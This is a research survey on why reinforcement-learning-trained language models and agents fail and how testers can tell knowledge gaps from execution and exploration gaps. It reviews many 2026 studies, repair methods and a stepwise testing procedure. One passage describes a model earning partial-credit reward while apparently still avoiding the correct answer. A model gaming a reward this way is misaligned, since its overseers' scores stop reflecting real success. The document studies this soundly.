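| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

The primed copies are better evidence than the released models, which differ in size and design as well as starting rate. Qwen3-1.7B learned the quote almost perfectly once its starting rate was 14%.

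Clay and colleagues write that the released Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but its success rate rose twentyfold. At a 10% success rate, more than half of all groups of eight would contain a success, so a longer run might have succeeded. The group size of eight comes from another of their experiments, which used random rewards, and the quote runs may have used a different size. The 25% and 4% figures therefore illustrate why a low starting rate slows training, but they don't predict how these runs would go.

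The 3.5% figure is not a general threshold either. Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised its success rate to just 10.2%. When a judge model also gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, the rate reached 92.2%.

They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour a model almost never showed before, but their results support a narrower claim. The model already solved the AIME problem about once in 25 attempts. The researchers wrote the partial-credit scheme from the problem's known solution, then tested the model on the same problem. Qwen3-8B never produced the film quote at the start, and it still never did after training with partial credit for similar text.

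### Failures that reinforcement learning leaves in place

A model may also get stuck partway through problems that it can sometimes solve. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, looked for where this happens in attempts by models already trained with RLVR. They collected phrases of three to six tokens, calculated how often attempts containing each phrase succeeded, and kept the phrases with the lowest success rates.

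For OLMo2-1B, a small model trained on GSM8K's school maths problems, these phrases were mostly self-corrections. Attempts containing "Let's recheck" succeeded 5.6% of the time. For stronger models on harder problems, the phrases named particular operations. For example, Qwen3-4B wrote "the inverse of A" in 56 attempts, all of which failed. The phrases mark points from which the model rarely recovers, but they don't cause the failures.

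Wang and Chen say that failures concentrate at these points, but their figures suggest that these points play a smaller role. In late training, about 7% of OLMo2-1B's attempts contained one of the phrases. Those attempts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. By that count, more than 90% of failed attempts contained none of the phrases.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of attempts reaching these points stayed between 5% and 7%, so training did not make the model avoid them. The success rate from these points rose only in step with overall accuracy. For 46% of the affected questions, another of the model's five attempts was correct, which suggests an execution gap.

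To repair this, Wang and Chen searched OLMo2's pretraining text for passages containing the phrases. They continued pretraining on 35 million tokens of this text, then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same settings. A control used the same amount of text containing neutral phrases such as "step 1". For OLMo2-1B, they tried the repair both before and after mid-training, a stage of further pretraining on text rich in reasoning. The table gives accuracy after reinforcement learning in five of their experimental conditions.

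| Model and tasks | No added text | Neutral text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K, before mid-training | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K, after mid-training | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| OLMo2-1B, mixed tasks, after mid-training | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed tasks | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths and science | 31.7% | 32.5% | 34.3% |

Targeted text beat neutral text in 10 of the 11 settings that Wang and Chen tried on GSM8K and mixed tasks. Its advantage over adding no text is less certain, because in the first row it is 0.8 points, and repeated runs under the same conditions typically differed by about one point. Before reinforcement learning, 35 million targeted tokens raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight maths and science benchmarks from 37.5% to 40.5%, but a billion lowered it to 18.8%.

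The repair worked better for missing operations than for unproductive habits. The success rate after "the inverse of A" rose from zero to 49.9%, although the phrase appeared in 2,219 attempts, up from 56, and many of those may have been at easier problems. "Let's recheck" appeared almost four times as often after the repair, but the success rate after it rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%.

Coverage barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Pass@32 was 91.2% for the base model, 90.6% after reinforcement learning alone, and 92.2% when targeted pretraining came before reinforcement learning. The last two results differ by eight problems, which Wang and Chen describe as near the limit of what a test of this size can detect.

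### Why hard problems gain so little

Nguyen and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to pretraining. They call the cause *primacy bias*, meaning that what a network learns first limits what it learns later. Pretraining gives a model internal features that suit the problems it saw most, and reinforcement learning mostly reuses those features with little change.

The first test of this idea used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In its pretraining data, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. GRPO reduced the network's coverage when the training examples were mostly common digits or an even mix. Training on mostly rare digits raised coverage at first, but the network then began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage.

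A linear approximation around the starting weights closely predicted the outputs of four language models trained with reinforcement learning, but did badly for two trained by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had therefore left the models near their starting point. This doesn't show that staying near it causes the narrowing, because any small change is easy to approximate this way.

More direct evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on maths problems of different difficulty and measuring pass@128.

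| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage best, although coverage barely rose. When Nguyen and colleagues extended this training to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell. The model solved more and more of the problems that the starting model had never solved, but it lost the ability to solve easier ones. These losses outweighed the gains on mathematics, where the starting model was already strong. On unfamiliar tasks, the model has less ability to lose, which may explain why long training looked better on ProRL's puzzles.

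Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, also blame training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, which gives a pass@256 of practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can still narrow the model's methods. In their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problems with seven or eight successes out of eight grew from 16% to 64% of the training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

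Yuan and colleagues then trained separate models, each only on problems with a set number of successes. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's only when they used problems with no successes. GRPO would produce no update from those groups, because every reward equals the group mean that it subtracts. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the mean. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including correct solutions the model has not yet sampled.

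### Suppressed or erased?

When a later checkpoint stops solving a problem, training may have erased the method or suppressed it, meaning that the model could still carry it out but almost never starts it. A suppressed method should need much less retraining to restore than an erased one.

Testers with access to token probabilities can measure how likely each token of a correct solution from the old checkpoint is under the new one. Suppose model C's old checkpoint wrote, "By Pick's theorem, the area is 30 + 6 − 1." If the new checkpoint gives "Pick's" a very low probability but still gives the tokens that follow it a high one, training has suppressed the choice of method. If the formula has also become unlikely, C may have lost knowledge of the theorem.

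Testers who can't see the model's probabilities can raise the sampling temperature instead. Suppose training has reduced the chance of starting the right method to 0.1%, and a single alternative has the remaining 99.9%. A temperature of 1.5 raises the chance to about 1%, or around two starts in 200 attempts. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature can reveal more solutions but sometimes lowers accuracy. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, suspect that a temperature of 1.5 makes answers less coherent. A recovered solution is therefore good evidence of suppression, but continued failure is only weak evidence against it. Testers can reduce the side effects by raising the temperature only for the opening sentence.

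Testers can also ask for a different method. "Solve this without coordinates" gives C no information about Pick's theorem, "Use Pick's theorem" names the theorem, and a prompt that includes the formula supplies it. Testers should start with the least informative prompt and give the same prompts to a model that never had the method, such as A. If A succeeds too, the prompt is probably supplying what was missing.

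A short retraining needs the same control, and its examples must not show the lost method. C might train on geometry problems without grid points. If C starts using the theorem again and A does not, C had probably kept it.

The choice of retraining matters because reinforcement learning may fail even when the model retains much of a method. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to avoid 117, the correct answer to their AIME problem, which lowered its success rate to zero. Reinforcement learning with partial credit never restored the answer, but the average reward rose to about 0.6. Their scheme gives exactly 0.6 for completing all five intermediate steps, or for answering 118, the result of counting one solution twice. The model may therefore have been completing most of the solution while still avoiding the correct answer, which a test of final answers alone would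 have missed.

### Changing what the training rewards

The simplest repair is to stop training sooner. Yuan and colleagues compared this with two ways of shifting training away from problems that the model already solves. One skips any problem the model solves in at least six of eight attempts. The other, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much further training is likely to raise pass@k. With their settings, the weight for zero successes is two-thirds of the sum of the weights for all nine possible success counts (zero to eight). All the trained models in the table also used an algorithm that puts more weight on discouraging wrong answers than on reinforcing right ones.

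| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 passes through the data | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stopped after 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skipping mostly solved problems | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

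Stopping after five passes recovered most of the lost coverage on OlympiadBench and half of it on Minerva, but lowered single-attempt accuracy by two to three points. BBG recovered all of the lost coverage and lowered single-attempt accuracy by a similar or smaller amount. The paper gives two pass@256 figures for the 20-pass method on OlympiadBench, 73.7% and 74.6%, so differences of about a point may be noise.

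Other methods reward pass@k directly. A small increase in a problem's success rate p then raises the expected reward in proportion to k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, the same small increase raises the reward about 120 times as much when p is 1% as when p is 50%. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026), models trained this way reached an average pass@256 of 76.4%, and adding random noise to the weights during training raised it to 79.1%.

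Noise in the weights may work better than a higher temperature because it can change a whole attempt consistently, instead of disturbing each token separately. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) found that raising the temperature when the model's output became too uniform mostly produced more wrong answers. Two versions of the paper's weight-noise method produced fewer wrong or malformed attempts than ordinary GRPO.

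The effect of a bonus for variety depends on the kind of variety it rewards. An entropy bonus rewards a model for being less certain of each next token. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compared methods on two AIME exams and found that an entropy bonus did about as well as plain GRPO at every k up to 256. A bonus for differences in meaning between whole answers helped slightly, mainly at large k. The paper's own method, which reverses the signal from a self-distillation teacher, did best.

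Tuyls and colleagues measure variety by averaging the model's last-layer activations over each response. They give a larger bonus to responses whose average differs from the others in the group. If seven averages point in the same direction and the eighth is perpendicular to them, a simple version of their formula gives the eighth response a bonus of 0.5 and the others 0.125 each. The bonus provides a training signal even when all eight responses fail, but it favours unusual answers whether or not they are closer to being right.

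With this bonus, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed 80 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 to match what ordinary GRPO achieved with 256. With many attempts per problem, its coverage was at least as high as the starting model's on all three benchmarks tested. On AIME, a simpler method that gives larger rewards to improbable correct answers did slightly better up to 64 attempts.

A novelty bonus doesn't always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a search agent with a bonus for retrieving passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. It gained four problems and lost three, a smaller net gain than with the plain reward. The paper suggests that the agent's searches were already varied enough.

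### Bringing solutions back into training

d'Aliberti and colleagues store one correct example of each solution that the model finds during training and keep training on all of them equally. A method that the model found once then gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times. They tested this *replay* on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, using the five kinds of problem in ModeBench. Compared with a standard algorithm, their main version raised pass@8 by 90% and nearly doubled the effective number of different solutions. It also beat eight other RLVR methods on both measures when averaged across the five kinds of problem.

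When they replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, it kept fewer methods than when it practised each method equally, most clearly on graph colouring. They also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model. On average, a penalty strong enough to preserve as much variety as replay lowered accuracy, though it did better than replay on two of the five kinds of problem, where the starting model was already varied. Replay can only preserve what the model finds, so it cannot bring back a method that disappeared before storage began. Developers could fill the store with solutions from an older checkpoint, which for C would put Pick's theorem back into the training.

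Giving the model part of a solution can help with problems it almost never solves. If a solution has four steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.8% of attempts, and only 6% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Giving it the first two steps raises these figures to 9% and 53%. The model must eventually learn to begin without hints, so training has to withdraw them and the final test must not include them. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), which guides the model's exploration during training, reports the best or joint-best pass@128 on three competition benchmarks for every model and algorithm tested.

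Distillation can let one model search widely for solutions, even if the search makes it less reliable, and then train the final model on the correct ones. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports benefits from separating search and training in this way with several different exploration bonuses. In a related approach, DeepSeek-R1's developers fine-tuned its base model on correct solutions from a reinforcement-learning checkpoint, then began reinforcement learning again. Distilling solutions from an older checkpoint of the same model restores what training removed, while distilling them from a stronger model may teach methods that the model never had.

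Developers who still have the old checkpoint can also use it without retraining. Switching back to it entirely would lose the gains from training, but they can split the attempts between the two versions. With eight attempts from C and eight from its older checkpoint, the chance of solving the polygon problem is about 31%, compared with almost zero for sixteen attempts from C alone. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining answers from two independently trained models covered more solutions than either model did. Combining answers works best when a program can pick out the correct one, because a majority vote would usually discard a solution that only one version finds. Averaging the weights of the two checkpoints gives a single model that takes less compute to run, but it may not keep the abilities of both, so developers would have to test it as a new checkpoint.

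## How can failures be told apart when the model acts over many steps?

An agent can fail because it never found information it could have looked up. Suppose an agent must repair a website's login page, and a server log records the cause of the fault. The agent may never open the log, may open it and misread it, or may work out the cause correctly and then edit the wrong file. The login page stays broken in each case, so the final result doesn't show which of these happened.

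Lacking a fact at the start of a task isn't a knowledge gap if one command would supply it. An agent that can read logs but doesn't open the one containing the fact has an execution gap. An agent has a knowledge gap if it doesn't know how to investigate, or if it needs a fact that it doesn't know and the server doesn't contain.

Early actions also affect what the agent sees later. If it restarts the server and wipes the log, the rest of the task becomes harder. To compare agents on a late step, testers therefore have to start them all from the same state.

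An agent that explores its surroundings too little doesn't necessarily have an exploration gap, although training can cause both problems. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in simulated environments without a task and measured what share of the important objects, places and states they discovered. Training Qwen3-4B with GRPO to complete tasks lowered its average share from 28.5% to 18.8%. The trained model explores less when it has no goal, but it may still solve every task it solved before.

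### Scoring exploration from actions alone

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, score an agent's moves without looking at its reasoning. The agent moves around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells contain tasks, and the agent must complete some of these before others. The task names are meaningless codes, so general knowledge doesn't help.

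At each step, a program works out which moves could be useful. *Exploitation* here means using what the agent has already found.

| Situation | Useful moves | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Towards unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The final task is ready | Towards the final task | Exploitation error |
| Another task is ready, with no unvisited cells left | Towards that task | Exploitation error |
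| Another task is ready, with unvisited cells left | Towards either | Both |

A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful cell. That rule alone would miss an agent that paces between two useful cells, because every step brings it closer to one of them. The program also counts loops and repeated visits since the agent last made progress. It allows some backtracking because even an efficient explorer has to walk out of dead ends.

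Across 13 models, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, and the exploitation error rate for less than 1%. Part of this difference comes from the task's design, because an agent must discover the tasks before it can finish.

An agent that loses track of where it has been will revisit old ground, so an exploration error doesn't show that the agent tends to avoid exploring. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a running record of the cells and tasks it had found, its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053 and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. The record only organised information the agents had already received from the environment, so much of their apparent failure to explore was probably a failure to keep track of that information, which is an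 execution gap.

Models can also settle too early on a mediocre solution. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. A simple program spread 80% of its queries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point it had found. On one such curve, the program reached 94% of the maximum height with 36 queries and 97% with 48, while GPT-5, a 2025 model, reached 85% and 72%. GPT-5's drop with more queries may be noise, but in tests on 50 versions of each task, models generally did worse than the simple programs.

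The models performed better when the same total number of queries was split among several independent runs and the best result was kept. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this cannot help an ideal searcher on their tasks. It probably helps models because a new run isn't tied to the previous run's early choice.

### When more experiments don't help

In the simulated gene experiments of *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, agents did not make better diagnoses in sessions where they ran more experiments. They had usually seen the evidence they needed but had not used it.

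Each simulated organism has 20 genes and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent can raise, lower or block genes and observe the effect on three traits. It must name the fault before trying a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Changing another gene can compensate for a fault, so a test that counted only repairs would have missed the wrong diagnoses.

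The researchers could simulate every fault and experiment, so they knew which experiments would separate the true fault from other plausible ones. The available experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of 60 organisms. Where experiments could rule out a plausible alternative, agents ran at least one useful experiment in 91% of sessions. Only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct, although agents typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing useful evidence.

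To find where the reasoning failed, the researchers gave seven models the same records of past sessions, with different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and the result each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults and their predicted results | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
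| The full record only | 37–77% |

Models could find and interpret the decisive result in a long record when they knew what each fault predicted, but their accuracy fell when they had to work out the predictions themselves. The weakest model did no better than chance, which is about 50% when choosing between two faults. But the models had only 1,024 tokens for each response to the full records, which may be too few to trace effects through 20 genes. Repeating the test with a higher limit would help show whether the models lack the skill or were held back by the token limit.

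Changing the kind of experiment may help more than running more of them. Agents diagnosed the faulty gene correctly in 71% of sessions when they both blocked and boosted it, but in only 4% when they did just one. However, an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it both ways. A conventional program that blocked and boosted every gene diagnosed only 10% of the medium-difficulty organisms, so testing in both directions is not enough without good reasoning about the results. Randomly assigning some agents to test their main suspect both ways would show whether doing so improves diagnosis.

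### Comparing an agent with a fair reference

An agent may understand its situation and still act badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) try to separate this failure from a failure of understanding, using a simulation in which an agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Each week the agent sees imperfect signs of six hidden conditions: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a canal. For example, canal traffic collapses the same way in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure.

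Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The agent must write down its reasons with every weekly order, and another language model reads them to see which problems the agent noticed.

If a reference policy can see the hidden conditions, an agent's shortfall against it may only reflect missing information. Deb and Krishnan's reference receives the same observations as the agent. Each week, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, samples about 200 possible futures and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. They also run a simple policy that ignores all the signs and orders enough to bring stock up to a fixed level. The agent's skill score is

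skill = (simple policy's cost − agent's cost) / (simple policy's cost − reference's cost)

A skill score of 0 means the model performs as well as the simple policy, and a score of 1 means it performs as well as the reference. In one simulation, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Sonnet's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

Each of four models ran once on 50 simulated histories.

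| Model | Disruptions noticed | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Cheaper than the simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models noticed similar shares of the disruptions but had very different costs. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly in how they acted. Some responses were too weak and others too strong. During a long port blockage, Sonnet counted 104 units in transit as usable supply, ordered nothing more and ended with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight prices for four weeks, paying for air freight and ordering another 80 units when customers wanted about 20 a week.

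Stock shortages alone are a poor measure of this failure. The models ran short in 24 to 34% of the weeks when they correctly diagnosed a problem, but in only 11 to 19% of the disrupted weeks they misdiagnosed. Severe disruptions are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. Grok had the lowest shortage rate in correctly diagnosed weeks, although its costs were usually higher than the simple policy's.

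Naming a problem also doesn't show that the agent's beliefs about it were right. The reference uses the exact probability that each disruption will continue, while the agents receive only a general description. DeepSeek may have overspent because it expected the closure to last longer, which would be a wrong belief rather than a failure to act on a correct one.

The share of disruptions noticed doesn't count false alarms either. An agent that named all six problems every week would notice every disruption immediately but might waste money on protection it didn't need. DeepSeek and Grok had the shortest delays and the lowest skill, which would fit with more false alarms. Deb and Krishnan could rule out false alarms as the main reason Sonnet did worse than the simple policy in some runs, because about nine in ten of its air orders in those runs came during real disruptions. They give no such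 figure for DeepSeek or Grok.

Giving the agent the reference's probabilities each week would more directly separate the effects of its wrong beliefs from those of its choice of actions. The drop in its costs would estimate how much its wrong beliefs had added to them. Most of the remaining shortfall would come from its choice of actions.

### The knowing-doing gap

A *knowing-doing gap* occurs when an agent states the right action but takes a different one. Deb and Krishnan cite a 2025 experiment by Schmied and colleagues in which models chose repeatedly between options of uncertain value. The models reasoned correctly for 87% of decisions, but could still choose the option that looked best so far over the one their reasoning supported. STOCKTAKE uses the term more broadly, because its agents state a diagnosis but not necessarily the right order.

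Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied a single decision, whether to call a tool. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA. Each model answered every question ten times without tools. If any of the ten answers was wrong, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it used one. Tool use didn't match necessity on 27 to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31 to 42% of the factual questions.

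Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether the tool was necessary, and another to predict whether the model would call it. In most mismatches, the first probe correctly predicted whether the tool was necessary just before the model made the wrong choice. This happened even when the probe was very confident. They therefore conclude that the failure occurs between recognising the need for a tool and calling it.

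They then used the first probe to force or block the tool call. The table shows how often the resulting decision was wrong on new questions. It also includes the error rate for never using the tool, calculated from the full set of questions.

| Model and questions | Model decides | Never use the tool | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30% | 26% | 20% |
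| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 38% | 41% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 29% | 28% | 16% |

Taking the calculator away from Qwen would achieve most of the improvement on arithmetic, because Qwen's usual mistake was to call the calculator for sums it could do reliably by itself. Such calls waste time but needn't produce wrong answers. The evidence from Llama is stronger, because never using the calculator would leave Llama wrong on 41% of the arithmetic decisions. The probe must therefore have found information about which problems needed the calculator.

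The probe could be detecting long multiplications, which are usually harder, rather than a belief the model has about its own ability. It is still a useful repair, but "knowing" may overstate what it found. The results come from small models making one decision at a time, so they don't show how often this break causes failures over a long task.

### Finding a solution and recognising it

Agents often have to judge their own work, since nobody tells them whether an attempt has succeeded. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. They measured whether a model could find a solution in 32 attempts, pick a successful attempt from a group, and predict its chance of success before starting. These are the results on the 100 tasks of OpenThoughts-TBLite.

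| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| At least one success in 32 attempts | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Success when choosing from Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Predicted minus actual success rate (percentage points) | 38 | 22 | 13 |

Each attempt starts in a fresh copy of the environment, so mistakes in one attempt cannot affect the next. With 32 attempts, the small models came much closer to GLM-5.2, which suggests many of their single-attempt failures were execution gaps. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B rose from 31.5% to 61.8%, about the same as GLM-5.2's 62.3% in one attempt.

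Finding a solution helps only if the model submits it. Qwen3.5-9B solved 85% of the TBLite tasks at least once in 32 attempts, but the attempt it picked was correct on only 54%. On about three tasks in ten, it had found a solution but would have submitted a wrong one. On one task, it rated 31 of the 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded. A reliable external test would fix this problem, but more sampling would not.

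The models judged attempts only from written logs, which were sometimes shortened, and could not run their own tests, so Suvarna and colleagues may have underestimated how well the models can check work. All three models judged the same attempts, so differences in attempt quality cannot explain GLM-5.2's advantage.

None of the models was good at predicting success. Suvarna and colleagues measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B 0.40. Predicting each model's average success rate for every task would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from its predictions would only bring its score roughly level with that baseline. An agent that used such predictions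 to decide when to ask for help would do little better than one that treated every task as equally hard.

### Helping at each stage

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, gave agents help at successive stages of a task. The agents built circuits in the video game Minecraft to light lamps in a required pattern. They had to learn details of how the game works. For example, a signal dies out after 15 blocks, and the component that renews it works in only one direction and adds a delay. The agents could press a button and watch the result up to 50 times per task.

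Each model attempted 25 tasks eight times, first without help and then with hints. The hints named something to investigate, such as "signal flow direction", without giving the answer. In the last condition, the model also had a "scientist" sub-agent that ran controlled experiments on request and wrote its findings in shared notes. The table gives the success rates for four of the eight models, three of which were leading models from late 2025.

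| Model | No help | Hints | Hints and scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute Gemini 3 Pro's 26.5-point gain from hints to difficulty noticing what it didn't know, the next 11.5 points to difficulty running experiments, and the remaining 36 points to difficulty applying knowledge. They also tested how the scientist recorded its findings. Gemini succeeded 58.0% of the time with free-form notes and 64.0% when each note gave a claim, its evidence, its limits and an example. This difference of 12 runs in 200 could be due to chance.

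The figure for applying knowledge is the least certain, because it includes every failure that the help did not fix. No model solved any task at the hardest level, which contains a fifth of the tasks, so that level alone accounts for 20 of Gemini's 36 points. None of the three conditions gave the agent the correct rules directly, so some of these failures may have come from rules it never discovered. The scientist could also consult a basic Minecraft wiki, so some of its benefit may have come from reading rather than experiments.

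Zhou and colleagues suggest that noticing missing knowledge is becoming the main obstacle for leading models. Hints helped the leading models a great deal, adding 26.5 points for Gemini, but they also added 27.0 points for Qwen3-32B, the weakest model tested, so the difficulty isn't limited to leading models.

### What a hint changes

An agent given a hint about signal direction learns the topic, but also learns that it has something to find out before it starts building. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their hints may have worked partly by prompting the agent to investigate first.

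A cue can have a large effect without any information about the task. Park and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-4.1's prompt telling it to prioritise exploration. The sentence contained no facts about the grid, but success rose from 63% to 80%. A sentence favouring exploitation lowered it to 50%, and one asking for a balance raised it to 72%. The exploration sentence also reduced exploration errors, from 0.123 to 0.099, so it changed the behaviour it was meant to change. (The baseline error rate differs from the 0.297 in the experiment with the running record, so the two sets of error rates are not comparable.)

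The same help can also affect two models differently. When Park and colleagues replaced the meaningless codes with names from a pasta recipe, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%, and its exploration errors increased.

For the Minecraft tasks, testers could separate the cue from the information by giving different runs different amounts of help:

- a general instruction to find out what it doesn't know before building
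- the same instruction with a topic that doesn't matter for the task
- the same instruction with the right topic
- the correct rule itself

If the general instruction works about as well as the right topic, the agent can already identify what to investigate and only needs a reminder to do so. If the right topic helps but the irrelevant one doesn't, the agent has trouble identifying what to investigate. If only the rule helps, the agent probably cannot discover it within the allowed number of trials. If the agent still fails with the rule in its prompt, it has trouble using the rule or lacks something else the task needs.

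## In what order should the tests be run, and which repair does each result call for?

Testers should check the simplest explanations first and supply missing information last. Giving a model the right fact or a partial answer can fix almost any failure, even a careless mistake, so a success with help is hard to interpret until testers know what the model can do without it.

### The procedure

Each problem goes through these steps in turn and leaves at the first one that accounts for its failure.

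1. Check the grader and the harness. Run a known correct solution and a known wrong one through the grader, read some failed attempts, and make sure that none were cut off. If a fair grader would have passed the attempt, correct the score and stop. If the harness was faulty, repair it and run the problem again.
2. Sample the model repeatedly under its default conditions. Stop if any attempt reaches the right answer by sound reasoning. The failure is an execution gap.
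3. Improve the prompt, tools and budget, and try light training on examples that leave out the facts and methods the problem needs. Stop if the model now finds a sound solution. This is also an execution gap.
4. Sample an earlier checkpoint under the same conditions, as many times as the trained model. Stop if it succeeds often enough to rule out a false loss by chance. The failure is an exploration gap.
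5. Supply the missing fact, then a plan, then the intermediate answers, and compare each with unrelated help of similar length. Stop when relevant help works and unrelated help does not. If the fact is enough, the model probably has a knowledge gap. If it needs a plan or intermediate answers, it may lack a skill or use it unreliably, so testers should sample the difficult step separately before choosing a label.
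6. Leave the remaining problems unclassified and record what was tried.

The first step can remove a large share of the failures. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on nine benchmarks with different instructions and harnesses. With a minimal harness, 93% of responses on SQuAD, a reading test, contained the right answer, but only 37% of answers matched the reference exactly. Judge models can produce larger errors. For one class of attack on AI agents, *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) found a gap of 73 to 100 percentage points between the success rate reported by a judge model and the rate at which the attack actually ran.

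A harness fault often affects several models. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) repaired a harness by studying the failures of GPT-5 mini. The repairs raised that model's score on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, from 43.3% to 61.7%. They also raised the scores of three other models by 5.5 to 9.5 points, which suggests that some of the fault was in the harness.

A search tool can make the result of step 3 misleading by supplying a fact the model lacks. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. It answered 5% correctly by itself and 72% when given passages from each question's source pages. Adding search at step 3 would therefore have classed most of these failures as execution gaps. If the model will normally work without search, search belongs at step 5.

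### A worked example

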